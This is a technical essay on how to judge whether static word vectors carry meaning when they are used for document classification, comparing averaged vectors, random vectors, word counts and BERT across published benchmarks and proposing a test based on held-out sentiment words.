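Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Researchers often do the same with whole reviews, emails and news articles, then train a classifier on the averages. The classifier's accuracy is a poor test of whether the vectors capture meaning, because meaningless vectors can also produce an accurate classifier, and a classifier trained on meaningful ones can be less accurate than one trained on plain word counts. How the classifier treats words that never appeared in its labelled documents is more informative.

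### Turning a document into one vector

If a document has n words with vectors v₁ to vₙ, its plain average is

z = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

Word order has no effect on z, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Common words such as *the* also contribute far more than rarer, more informative words such as *superb*, because they occur more often.

Weighted averages reduce the influence of common words. One of the weights in *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations* (Aldarmaki and Diab, 2018) is inverse document frequency, log(N/(1 + m)), where N is the number of texts in a collection and m is the number that contain the word. Among 10,000 reviews, a word found in 9,000 gets a weight of 0.1, and a word found in 20 gets 6.2. In *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, Arora, Liang and Ma (2017) used a/(a + p), where a is a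 small constant and p is the word's share of all the words in a large collection of texts. If a is 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of the collection gets a weight of 0.02, and a very rare word gets nearly 1. They then removed the main direction that the document vectors share, which mostly reflects grammar and common words. They justified this method with a version of the random-walk theory in which some words appear whatever the topic.

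Paragraph vectors, also known as doc2vec, are learned through training instead of computed by averaging word vectors. Le and Mikolov (2014) introduced them in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* because averages lose word order, and word counts treat *powerful*, *strong* and *Paris* as equally different. Each document gets its own vector, which training adjusts to predict the document's words. The "distributed memory" version combines the document's vector with the vectors of several consecutive words to predict the next word. The "distributed bag of words" version predicts words from the document's vector alone. To produce a vector for a new document, the program freezes everything it has learned and adjusts only that vector.

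The second version is closer to an average than it looks. Suppose it uses skip-gram's probability formula, with the document's vector d in place of the middle word's. The total log-probability of the document's n words is then

n × (d·ū − log Σ exp(d·u′)),

where ū is the average output vector of those words and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The document affects this expression only through n and ū, and n doesn't change which d is best. So the learned vector is a non-linear function of an average. Le and Mikolov used a faster approximation, hierarchical softmax, for which this isn't exactly true, but the document's vector still depends only on its word counts.

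Paragraph vectors are a poor test of word vectors, because good results may come from the extra training on each document. The results can also depend on the order of the documents. In *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) could match Le and Mikolov's best result on film reviews only when they didn't shuffle the training and test data, and they consider that result invalid.

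### The averaging identity

A linear classifier gives a document the score w·z + b, where w holds its weights and b is the intercept. If z is a plain average, this score equals

[(w·v₁ + b) + (w·v₂ + b) + … + (w·vₙ + b)] / n.

The document's score is the average of the scores the same classifier would give each of its words alone. A five-word review whose words score 3, 0, 0, −1 and −1 gets a score of 0.2.

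A bag-of-words classifier also adds up one weight per word, but training can set each weight freely. The classifier on averaged vectors is a bag-of-words classifier in which each word's weight must be a linear function of its vector. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 300 numbers per word, training sets 300 coefficients and an intercept, which determine the scores of all 50,000 words.

The identity also holds for weighted averages, with each word's contribution multiplied by its weight. Removing a shared direction from the document vectors also preserves the identity. A linear classifier could already ignore that direction, so removing it doesn't expand what the classifier can do, though it may make training easier.

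Two common choices break the link between the classifier and the original word vectors. One is to add a hidden layer, as Le and Mikolov did for film reviews, because the document's score is then no longer an average of word scores. The other is to keep adjusting the word vectors while training on the labels. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) studies a classifier that does this and finds that it would be just as accurate with a single number per class for each word instead of a word vector. The classifier's accuracy therefore reveals little about vectors learned from unlabelled text. A test of word vectors should keep them fixed and use a linear classifier.

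### Why meaningless vectors can classify documents

Random word vectors can be useful to a document classifier, even though each word's weight must then be a linear function of meaningless numbers. Let x be the list of a document's word counts and A the matrix whose columns are the word vectors, so that the sum of the document's word vectors is Ax. If the vectors are random, Ax is a random projection of the word counts. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection nearly preserves the distances between documents when it has enough dimensions.

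We can also estimate the word counts from the projection. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (Demski, Ustun and colleagues, 2014) notes that random vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles to each other, so the dot product of one word's vector with the sum of a document's word vectors is close to that word's count. Suppose *superb* occurs twice in a document, along with 98 other words that occur once each. With 300 numbers per word, the dot product is 2, with a typical error of √(98/300), or about 0.57.

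Classification depends only on the total score, but errors from many words add up. Suppose 500 words have weights of +1 or −1 and the rest have 0. A review with 100 different words, of which 10 are positive and 4 negative, should score 6. If β is the list of weights and the classifier uses its projection, Aβ, the typical error in the score is √500 × √100 / √d, where d is the length of each word vector.

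| Numbers per word | Typical error in the score | Chance that the score is still above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12.9 | 68% |
| 1,600 | 5.6 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 99.6% |

So 300 meaningless numbers per word are enough to classify documents better than chance, and with 10,000 almost no accuracy is lost. A classifier trained on the projected documents can do better than this, because it can adapt to the particular vectors.

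Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, proved a general result of this kind. Compressed sensing is the theory of how to recover a long list that is mostly zeros, such as a document's word counts, from a small number of weighted sums. Their theorem requires that the projection nearly preserve lengths:

(1 − ε)|x| ≤ |Ax| ≤ (1 + ε)|x|,

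where x is the difference between the word counts of any two documents and ε is the allowed distortion. The proof starts from the fact that a regularised linear classifier trained on word counts is a weighted sum of its training documents. Its score for a new document therefore depends only on dot products between documents. A projection that nearly preserves lengths also nearly preserves these dot products, so a projected copy of the classifier gives nearly the same scores. Training directly on the projected documents should then find a classifier that is about as good.

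The extra prediction error is at most proportional to √(ε + log(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of training documents and δ sets the probability that the guarantee fails. This bound also grows with the size of the best word-count classifier's weights.

The guarantee is weak at ordinary vector sizes. The number of dimensions it requires is proportional to the maximum document length divided by ε², times a logarithmic factor, where ε is the allowed distortion. For documents of up to 230 words, the average length of the film reviews Le and Mikolov used, even a distortion of 50% gives 230/0.25 = 920 before that factor and any constants. The theorem therefore doesn't explain good results with 300 random numbers per word, but it shows that vectors with enough dimensions can come close to the accuracy of word counts without encoding any meaning. In the experiments, random vectors did approach the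 accuracy of word counts on film reviews as the number of dimensions increased.

### Learned vectors compress real documents better

The theorem doesn't cover learned vectors, because training is meant to give similar words similar vectors, which violates the theorem's condition. If *excellent* and *superb* had identical vectors, two reviews that differed only in which of these words they used would have different word counts but the same vector sum.

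Arora, Khodak and colleagues found that learned vectors preserve word counts in real documents better than random vectors do, although the reasoning above might lead us to expect the opposite. They added up the word vectors of film reviews and of single sentences from reviews, then looked for the word counts with the smallest total that would produce the same sum. Near-perfect recovery took half as many numbers per word with vectors trained on Amazon reviews as with random vectors. When they replaced the real documents with words picked at random, the random vectors did better at 200 numbers per word.

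They trace this to a geometric condition. If counts can't be negative, recovery works when a flat boundary can pass through the vectors of all the document's words, with the origin and the vectors of all other words on one side. Words that occur in the same documents tend to have vectors that lie close together, which makes such a boundary easier to find. This is evidence that the vectors cluster words people use together, but not that *superb* and *excellent* lie on the same side of a boundary between praise and criticism.

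This complicates a natural control, which is to compare learned vectors with random vectors that have as many numbers per word. If the learned vectors do better, they must contain useful information from the training text. But part of their lead may come from storing each word's identity more efficiently, and the classifier could then learn from the labels what each word implies.

### Why word counts can win anyway

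A linear classifier on averaged vectors can also do worse than one on word counts even when the vectors have linear structure, because regularisation makes it hard to give very different scores to words with similar vectors. Suppose the vectors of *good* and *bad* have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, which is plausible for opposites that appear in the same contexts. They are only 0.45 apart, so to score them +1 and −1, the classifier needs a weight vector w with a length of at least 2/0.45, or about 4.5. If the two vectors were at right angles, a length of 1.4 would be enough. Regularisation penalises the squared length, so the penalty for separating the similar words is ten times as large. Word counts avoid this problem because each word has its own weight.

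That freedom is more valuable when labels are plentiful. Arora, May and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Contextual Embeddings*, using Gaussian process regression. This method starts by assuming that words with similar vectors have similar values, then revises its estimates as data arrive. In the simplest case, m observations of a word get a share m/(m + r) of the weight in its estimate, and the initial guess gets the rest. Here r is the variance of the noise in one observation divided by the variance of the guess. If r is 20, one observation gets 5% of the weight, 20 get 50% and 1,000 get 98%, at which point similar words hardly affect the estimate.

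They argue that random vectors should therefore match learned ones once there are enough labels. This is true if the model can set each word's value independently. A linear classifier on 300-dimensional vectors has only 300 weights to learn, so it can't do this for 50,000 words, however many labels it has. A classifier trained on word counts has a weight for each word, so it may overtake the vector classifier and stay ahead. If word counts do better with 25,000 labelled reviews, that shows the restricted word values aren't ideal for the task, but not that the vectors lack a direction for sentiment. It is a more serious problem for the claim that learned vectors have meaningful linear structure if they have no advantage even with 50 labelled reviews.

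### *Excellent* is labelled and *superb* is new

Learned vectors should help when a test review contains a word that never appears in the labelled data. Suppose the training set has two reviews, "excellent film" (positive) and "dreadful film" (negative), and the test review is "superb film".

The learned vectors are excellent (3, 1), superb (2, 1), dreadful (−3, 1) and film (0, 1). The random vectors are excellent (1, 2), superb (−1, 1), dreadful (−2, 1) and film (1, −3). In each case, the classifier's weights are the average positive document minus the average negative document, and the boundary is halfway between the two averages. With these numbers, every intercept is 0.

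For the learned vectors, the two training reviews average to (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1), so the weights are (3, 0). The random vectors give averages of (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1), so their weights are (1.5, 0.5). The resulting scores are:

| | Word counts | Random vectors | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| dreadful | −0.5 | −2.5 | −9 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0 | −1 | 6 |
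| "superb film" | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |

All three classifiers get both training reviews right. Word counts give *superb* a weight of 0 because the training data contains no evidence about it, so the test review falls on the boundary. The random vectors give the wrong answer, but only by chance. If the random vector for *superb* had been (1, −1), the review would have scored +0.5. Only the learned vectors let the classifier apply what it learned about *excellent* to *superb*.

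The vectors could also carry the wrong information. Critics use *superb* and *dreadful* about the same films, actors and scripts, so a program that learns from nearby words might place the two close together. Topics such as baseball and hockey are easier to tell apart, because words like *goalie* and *puck* occur together. Success with new words is therefore weaker evidence of a boundary on a topic task than on a sentiment task.

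### Evidence from documents with more new words

Of the comparisons of random and learned vectors, the one by Arora, May and colleagues comes closest to this test. They compared random vectors, GloVe and BERT (an early language model from Google) on six tasks that involved classifying short texts and one that involved labelling names. They split each task's test items in half. They split the short texts by how many of a text's words were missing from the labelled training data, and the names by how rarely each word had appeared there.

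In all seven tasks, random vectors fell further behind BERT in the half with more new or rare words, while GloVe did so in only two. Subtracting one set of gaps from the other shows that GloVe's lead over random vectors was larger in that half for every task, by 0.7 to 6.4 percentage points. We should expect this if learned vectors help a classifier deal with new words.

This evidence is indirect. The texts with more new words may differ in other ways, and they still contain familiar words that the classifier can use. The classifiers were neural networks that use word order, so the averaging identity doesn't apply to them. The random vectors had 800 numbers per word while the GloVe vectors had 300, which if anything favoured the random ones.

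### Testing the unseen words directly

For a linear classifier on plain averages, the identity lets us test single words, even though the classifier was trained on labelled documents. We can look directly at its score for *superb*, which is better than adding the word to a review. Replacing a neutral word with *superb* in a review of n words changes the review's score by the difference between the two words' scores, divided by n. In a review of 230 words, this change is tiny, and other words will usually determine the result.

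The test goes as follows:

1. Take positive and negative words from a published list, including ratings of how positive each word is. Group inflections and close relatives, such as *superb* and *superbly*.
2. Hold out some of the groups, and remove every training document that contains any of their words. Long reviews contain many such words, so it may be necessary to hold out a few groups at a time and repeat.
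3. Train linear classifiers on 50, 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 of the remaining documents, or as many as there are, using word counts, random vectors and learned vectors. Choose the regularisation for each without touching the test words or documents.
4. Record accuracy on ordinary test documents at each size, then score every held-out word.
5. Repeat the word scoring after shuffling the learned vectors among the held-out words.

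The word vectors must stay fixed during step 3. Otherwise, training moves the vectors of words in the labelled data while new words keep their old vectors, and this mismatch often leads to errors (Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues, 2015, *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces*). A failure on unseen words could then come from the training method rather than the original vectors.

Researchers who also want a result for whole documents can pick test reviews that contain held-out words but no other words from the list. A classifier based on word counts should be about 50% accurate on a balanced set of these reviews. If it does better, the reviews contain other clues, and only the improvement of the learned vectors over word counts matters.

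"Random vectors" must mean that each word gets random numbers unrelated to its use. The vectors that Demski and colleagues tested on analogies start from random numbers, but they don't qualify because each word's vector is the sum of the random vectors of the words that occur around it, which makes it a compressed record of real co-occurrences. In *No Training Required*, Kiela and Wieting found that trained sentence encoders gain surprisingly little over random methods, but they randomized only the network that combines the word vectors and used trained word vectors.

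### Which results would support which claim

*Superb* may get the right score only because it is close to *excellent*. We can test whether closeness is enough by giving each held-out word the average bag-of-words weight of the nearest labelled words and counting how often that average has the right sign. The most informative cases are the held-out words for which it has the wrong sign. If the linear classifier gets those words right more often than it does with shuffled vectors, the boundary extends beyond small groups of near-synonyms.

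In another test of clusters, Aldarmaki and Diab averaged word vectors over posts from eight online newsgroups and had a program sort the posts into three clusters without using labels. They then measured purity, the share of posts that belong to the most common category in their cluster, using sport, computers, and religion or politics as the categories. Purity was 0.85 for averages of learned vectors, 0.62 for lists of which words each post contained, and 0.56 for averages of random vectors. Putting all the posts into one cluster would score about 0.42. Since the program had no labels, plentiful labels can't explain why the learned vectors did better. The result shows that posts on similar topics have similar averages, but it doesn't test for boundaries within a topic.

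| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words lie close together | Nearest labelled neighbours predict the sign of held-out words better than after shuffling | Neighbours predict no better than after shuffling |
| A flat boundary splits off a category | Held-out words fall on the right side, even when their neighbours point the wrong way | Only words with close relatives in the labelled data come out right |
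| A graded property runs along a direction | Scores of held-out words rise with human ratings among positive words alone, and among negative words alone | Positive and negative words separate, but the order within each group is no better than after shuffling |

A bad result on held-out words could mean that the vectors have no boundary for the property, or that the labelled documents weren't enough to find it. To help distinguish these, a second classifier can be trained directly on other labelled words from the same list and tested on the same held-out words. If it succeeds, the boundary exists and the documents weren't enough to find it. If both classifiers fail, even though the second had plenty of training words, that is stronger evidence against a boundary.

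None of these results is evidence about whether a relation has the same offset for every word pair, because the document classifier never uses the pairing of *king* with *queen*.

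## Results of document classification with word vectors

PaulHoule objected to Word2Vec and GloVe mainly on practical grounds. He had watched text-processing projects built on these vectors fail, and he estimated the lost investment at more than $20 million. In his account, the vectors gave no consistent gain, had no information about words outside their vocabulary, and merged the different meanings of words such as *bat*. BERT, which computes a new vector for a word in each sentence, then overtook them. For everyday classification tasks, he recommends either BERT with a simple classifier on top or a bag of words.

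Most published comparisons test averaged word vectors against word counts, which helps a developer choose between the two. Few studies also test random vectors, and only that comparison can show whether the classifier benefits from the information that training added to the word vectors.

### Averaged vectors against word counts

Szymański and Kawalec (2019) tested averaged word vectors on subsets of the Polish and English Wikipedias. They used three classifiers to predict the categories that people had assigned to each article. Averaged vectors did not outperform word counts. Results improved when they combined the vectors with kernel transformations instead, so averaging may be part of the reason. They found the vectors usable for classification but did not compare them with random vectors.

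DS lore's 2016 blog post *Text Classification With Word2Vec* reports a similar result for 7,674 Reuters news stories with eight topic labels. The best score, 0.966, came from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. It used TF-IDF features, which multiply each word's count by its inverse document frequency. Averaged Word2Vec vectors with the same weighting scored 0.954, and a plain average of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors scored 0.927. The vectors went into a different classifier, made of 200 decision trees, so the gap reflects the classifier as well as the features. The vectors had a clear advantage only when very few labeled stories were available.

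In the post's final test, after training on *Berlin* and *London* (capitals), *cow* and *cat* (animals), and *pink* and *yellow* (colours), the GloVe classifier correctly labelled the unseen words *Madrid*, *dog* and *red*. A classifier using word counts can't generalise to unseen words like this, but random guessing would get all three right one time in 27.

Arora, Khodak and colleagues made a fairer comparison because they used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, throughout. They represented each text as the sum of its words' GloVe vectors, which had 1,600 numbers each and were trained on Amazon product reviews.

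| Task | Word counts | Counts of words and word pairs | Summed GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) | 91.0% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Positive or negative opinions (MPQA) | 85.1% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Types of question, six labels (TREC) | 86.8% | 90.0% | 85.2% |
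| Stanford film-review sentences, two labels (SST) | 80.7% | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| The same, five labels | 36.8% | 39.0% | 45.7% |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3% | 90.0% | 89.2% |

The vectors beat single-word counts on seven of the eight tasks, by 0.9 to 8.9 points, so averaging can help. However, the vectors had the advantage of being trained on text that resembles most of the tasks. Their lead over single-word counts was smallest on IMDB, which has 25,000 labelled reviews, most of them much longer than a sentence. Each word appears many times in that data, so information about similar words is less useful to a classifier. Adding word pairs to the counts was enough to put them ahead of the vectors on this task.

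Papariello, Bampoulidis and Lupu (2020), in *On the Replicability of Combining Word Embeddings and Retrieval Models*, found the opposite on one of the same tasks. For film-review sentences, TF-IDF features scored 75.9% and averaged Word2Vec vectors no more than 71.4%. For subjective and objective sentences, the two were nearly level, at 89.3% and 89.2%. They used both methods as baselines while trying to reproduce the reported advantage of a more elaborate way to combine word vectors, which they couldn't confirm.

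The results for film-review sentences can be lined up, because three studies used the same set of about 10,700 labelled sentences with logistic regression:

| Features | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Word2Vec, 50 numbers per word | 70.1% | Papariello and colleagues |
| Averaged Word2Vec, 100 numbers per word | 71.4% | Papariello and colleagues |
| TF-IDF, 5,000 words | 75.9% | Papariello and colleagues |
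| Word counts | 77.1% | Arora, Khodak and colleagues |
| Pooled GloVe, 300 numbers, web text | 77.3% | Kiela and Wieting |
| Summed GloVe, 1,600 numbers, Amazon reviews | 79.6% | Arora, Khodak and colleagues |

The two results based on words alone are close together, while the four based on vectors differ by almost ten points. Longer vectors did better, as probably did vectors trained on more suitable text. Papariello and colleagues also prepared their text differently, removing very common words using a standard list that includes *not*. PaulHoule was therefore right that the gain isn't consistent, and a developer can't know beforehand whether a downloaded set of vectors will beat word counts.

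Papariello and colleagues also tested document search, where PaulHoule calls BERT a breakthrough. Averaged Word2Vec vectors alone had a mean average precision of 3.8 out of 100, against 22.8 for BM25, a standard formula based on word counts. Combining the two gave 23.8, but that 1-point gain over BM25 is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. The vectors did far better than TF-IDF when the researchers automatically grouped newsgroup posts without using labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the true newsgroups, TF-IDF scored 0.4, averaged Word2Vec 31.5 and one kind of paragraph vector 53.3.

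### Disputed scores for paragraph vectors

In 2014 Le and Mikolov reported an error rate of 7.42% on the IMDB reviews, or 92.6% accuracy. They learned paragraph vectors from 75,000 reviews, including the 25,000 labelled ones, and fed them to a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. *Sentiment Analysis Using Averaged Weighted Word Vector Features* (2020) reports that Wang and Manning had already reached 91.2% with word counts. They combined a support vector machine with naive Bayes, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in one kind of review than in the other.

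Mikolov also co-wrote the retest by Mesnil and colleagues, who could match the 2014 result only without shuffling the reviews, so they rejected it. The order could matter, for example, if a file lists all the positive reviews before the negative ones. The output vectors shared by all reviews keep changing as the program works through the file, so a review's own vector can partly reflect its position. If the test reviews come in the same order, that information reveals the label. Mesnil and colleagues still found paragraph vectors useful in a system that combined them with reweighted word counts and language models.

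A later method, which replaced the dot product in paragraph vectors with cosine similarity, had a similar problem. Its developers combined the new vectors with counts of words and phrases and reported 97.42% accuracy on IMDB. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (2022) corrected this to 93.68%, which means 935 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews were classified correctly. The corrected accuracy was only 0.55 percentage points higher than that of the document vectors alone.

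Scores for document vectors also depend on whether the training text includes the test reviews, without their labels. Mesnil and colleagues allowed this. *Efficient Vector Representation for Documents through Corruption* (2017) reports results both with and without the test reviews. Its method trains word vectors so that their plain average represents a document well. It matched or slightly beat paragraph vectors and was much faster on new text, taking 7 seconds for the 25,000 test reviews, compared with over 4 minutes for paragraph vectors.

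Paragraph vectors are a poor test of word vectors, but good word vectors help to train paragraph vectors. *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation* (2016) found that starting the training from pretrained skip-gram vectors improved results on a smaller collection of documents and never made them worse.

### Learned vectors against random ones

In their main experiments, Kiela and Wieting kept GloVe's trained word vectors and randomised only the encoder, the network that turns a sentence's word vectors into one vector. The simplest of their three random encoders multiplies each 300-number word vector by a table of random numbers to get 4,096 numbers, then pools these over the sentence. InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average over ten tasks. SkipThought, which took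 about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder, though it used older word vectors. So training the encoder added little, but these experiments can't show whether training the word vectors mattered.

In an appendix, however, Kiela and Wieting randomised the word vectors too. They pooled each sentence's word vectors without an encoder and trained logistic regression on the pooled vectors. This is close to the matched control needed to test word vectors. They tried six ways of drawing the random numbers, and the table shows the best result for each task, which slightly favours the random vectors.

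| Task | Random, 300 numbers | Random, 4,096 numbers | GloVe, 300 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 62.9% | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 72.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 80.5% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Opinions (MPQA) | 73.7% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| Question types (TREC) | 72.4% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| Stanford film-review sentences (SST) | 62.4% | 76.0% | 80.0% |

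GloVe scored 7 to 18 points higher than random vectors of the same length. Trained vectors store word counts about twice as efficiently as random ones, but this advantage is far too small to explain the results, since GloVe with 300 numbers also beat random vectors with 4,096 on five of the six tasks. The trained vectors must also make good word weights easier to find, which would happen if words with similar effects on the label had similar vectors.

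Question types are the exception. A few words, such as *who* and *where*, probably matter most for classifying questions, and random vectors keep individual words distinct. Word counts also beat summed GloVe vectors on this task.

The control may not test for a flat boundary between words, because Kiela and Wieting chose between averaging a sentence's word vectors and taking the largest value of each coordinate. If they used the largest value, the classifier's score is no longer an average of single-word scores.

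Arora, May and colleagues also included random vectors. They trained on the full labelled data and on random samples of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of it, and kept the vectors fixed throughout. For the short texts below, the classifier was a small convolutional network, which looks at runs of three to five words.

| Task | Random, 800 numbers | GloVe, 300 numbers | BERT, 768 numbers | Smallest sample with which BERT still beat GloVe on the full data |
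|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 72.5% | 79.0% | 85.9% | 1/16 |
| Stanford film-review sentences (SST) | 80.4% | 85.2% | 91.6% | 1/64 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 89.0% | 94.4% | 97.7% | 1/16 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% | 1/4 |
| Question types (TREC) | 85.5% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 1/4 |
| Opinions (MPQA) | 84.9% | 88.7% | 89.6% | full data |

With all the labels, GloVe scored 1.5 to 6.5 points higher than random vectors on these tasks. It was ahead on 13 of the study's 15 tasks. The exceptions were judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where random vectors scored 5.5 points higher, and a small task about whether one sentence follows from another. Space alone again doesn't explain GloVe's lead, but because these networks use word order, we can't attribute the lead to a linear function of single words.

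As the labelled data grew, GloVe and random vectors improved quickly and generally narrowed BERT's lead. Arora, May and colleagues expect both to match BERT on many tasks given enough data. In support, they mention proprietary tasks at a large technology company in which both did about as well as BERT or slightly better, but they report no scores. Like PaulHoule's failed projects, this is workplace experience that outsiders can't check. It also supports one of his points, because if random vectors do as well as GloVe when data is plentiful, a company gains little from downloading GloVe. The study has no word-count baseline, so it doesn't settle his dispute over the bag of words.

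### Missing words, ambiguous words and BERT

Programs usually skip words outside the vocabulary or give them a vector of zeros, as Kiela and Wieting did. PaulHoule had this problem with medical texts, where he thought half of the critical information was lost. Word counts avoid the problem as long as the word occurs in the labelled documents.

GloVe has an advantage over word counts for words like *superb*, which had a vector but was missing from the labelled reviews, but a disadvantage for a drug name that is in the labelled documents but not in GloVe. The "unseen" words in the study by Arora, May and colleagues are like *superb*, so GloVe's good results on them aren't evidence against PaulHoule's objection.

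None of these comparisons measured how much the missing entries reduced accuracy. On the Reuters stories in the DS lore post, Word2Vec vectors trained on the stories scored 0.951, compared with 0.927 for the downloaded GloVe vectors. Better coverage, a closer match in subject, or both may explain the difference. BERT handles rare words better because it splits them into smaller pieces that have entries.

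Arora, May and colleagues provide better evidence on ambiguity. For a name-labelling task, they counted how many different labels each word had in the training data. *Washington*, for instance, appeared as a person, a place and an organisation. BERT's lead over GloVe was 5.9 points larger in the more ambiguous half of the test data. For short texts, they measured ambiguity by whether a text's words clearly favoured one label, and BERT's lead was larger in the ambiguous half for five of the six tasks. This second measure reflects mixed evidence for a label rather than words with several meanings, so only the result for names bears on *bat*.

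BERT beat GloVe on all 15 tasks, so PaulHoule was right that it overtook static vectors. His preference for BERT over word counts holds less generally. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Classifier* that linear classifiers on bag-of-words features were competitive on many datasets, and that BERT may reach its best results only when developers apply it properly. With only 10 or 20 labelled film reviews, the document vectors retested in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* beat RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

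### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2014 to 2020 are now of historical interest, since few people would choose averaged GloVe vectors for a new system. Word counts have remained more useful. The survey *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (2026) places static vectors in the second of four phases of development, before contextual models and sentence embeddings, but still calls the bag of words a strong baseline. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) cites work in which a support vector machine on TF-IDF features performed comparably to transformers such as RoBERTa on certain specialised texts.

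Some recent comparisons omit static word vectors. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) used word counts, TF-IDF and a multilingual sentence embedding as features for its simpler classifiers. This choice of features is close to PaulHoule's advice to ignore anything between a bag of words and BERT.

*Word Embedding Techniques for Classification of Star Ratings* (2025) reports a result much like the collapse PaulHoule described. With a support vector classifier and 1,000 reviews in two classes, averaged Word2Vec vectors had an F1 of 0.93, close to the 0.95 for TF-IDF. With 5,000 reviews, TF-IDF stayed at 0.95 and Word2Vec fell to 0.47. Averaged BERT vectors reached only 0.62.

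Five times as much data shouldn't halve the score of a working classifier. A more likely explanation is that the classifier failed to fit the larger set. If one class made up 89% of the reviews and the study averaged F1 over both classes, labelling every review with that class would score 0.47. BERT's score also dropped, so a weakness of static vectors can't be the only cause. TF-IDF did not stand out in the same way with the study's other classifiers. Running the same test with random vectors and plotting the training accuracy would help show whether fitting failed.

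### Pain and emotion in averaged vectors

The newest results come from Barenholtz. Other researchers had found that they could use language models' internal vectors to distinguish descriptions of pain from other descriptions, and to identify which emotion a character in a story feels. Barenholtz wanted to test whether averages of static word vectors could be used in the same way, as he had done for places and dates, rather than to build a useful classifier.

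The main pain test has 200 short first-person sentences, each ending with "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain; a typical one describes a knife slicing into a finger. The other half are controls describing fear, other negative emotions, bad events, neutral situations or harmless bodily sensations. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors of each sentence and removed the main directions in which the controls varied. He then computed a pain direction by subtracting the average control from the average pain sentence in the training set. The score of a new sentence was its projection onto this direction.

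The measure is AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. If three pain sentences score 5, 3 and 2 and two controls score 4 and 1, the pain sentence scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means every pain sentence scores higher than every control.

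| Method | AUC on held-out sentences |
|---|---|
| Best keyword baseline | 0.73 |
| GloVe | 0.85 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 |
| fastText | 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 |

Independent reviewers tested several classifiers based on surface features of the words on the same sentences, and the keyword baseline was the best of these. Barenholtz's margins of about 0.01 reflect only the variation from splitting the sentences differently. With 100 sentences on each side, sampling error alone is about ±0.05, but the lead over the keyword baseline is more than twice that.

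The pain direction is only partly specific to pain. When Barenholtz built directions for pain and fear by subtracting neutral sentences, their cosine similarity in GloVe was 0.61. The original pain direction had a similarity of only 0.05 with fear, but its controls included sentences about fear, so subtracting them had removed much of what pain and fear share. The original direction also separated pain only weakly from intense positive experiences, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the language models separated the two in every case. The static vectors seem to have captured a mixture of distress and intensity, along with something more specific to pain.

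Barenholtz reported no random-vector control for pain or emotion. For pain, the keyword baseline is a partial substitute. Averaged random vectors can only use the identity of words that appear in both training and test sentences, and the classifiers based on surface features had access to much the same information. Random vectors are therefore unlikely to score much higher than 0.73, but this should still be tested because the direction was built differently from the keyword classifiers.

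To test emotion classification, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions. A language model wrote them under instructions never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. He held out 188 stories on 25 topics that didn't occur in training, and used the training stories to build a direction for each emotion. Classifying the held-out stories with these directions gave the right emotion for 41% of them with GloVe, 48% with Word2Vec and 51% with fastText. Always choosing the most common emotion would have been right 11% of the time.

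A classifier can still learn from word identity when the stories don't name the emotion. If sad characters cry in many of the training stories, it can learn that *tears* goes with sadness, even with random vectors. The same problem affects a second test, on Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, where the static vectors had an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered this by only about 0.01. But the full training set has 43,410 labelled comments, from which a classifier on random vectors could also learn a great deal about individual words.

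One version of the story test has the control built in. Barenholtz made a direction for each emotion without labelled stories, by taking the vector of the emotion's name and subtracting the average vector of the other 11 names. These directions identified 28% to 33% of the emotions correctly. Random vectors should score about 8% (one in 12), because the random vector for an emotion's name has no relation to the vectors of the words in a story that never uses that name. The information must therefore come from the vectors' training text, where names of emotions appear in the same contexts as the words people use to describe them. This is good evidence that related words lie close together, and the result doesn't require a separate boundary or direction for each emotion.
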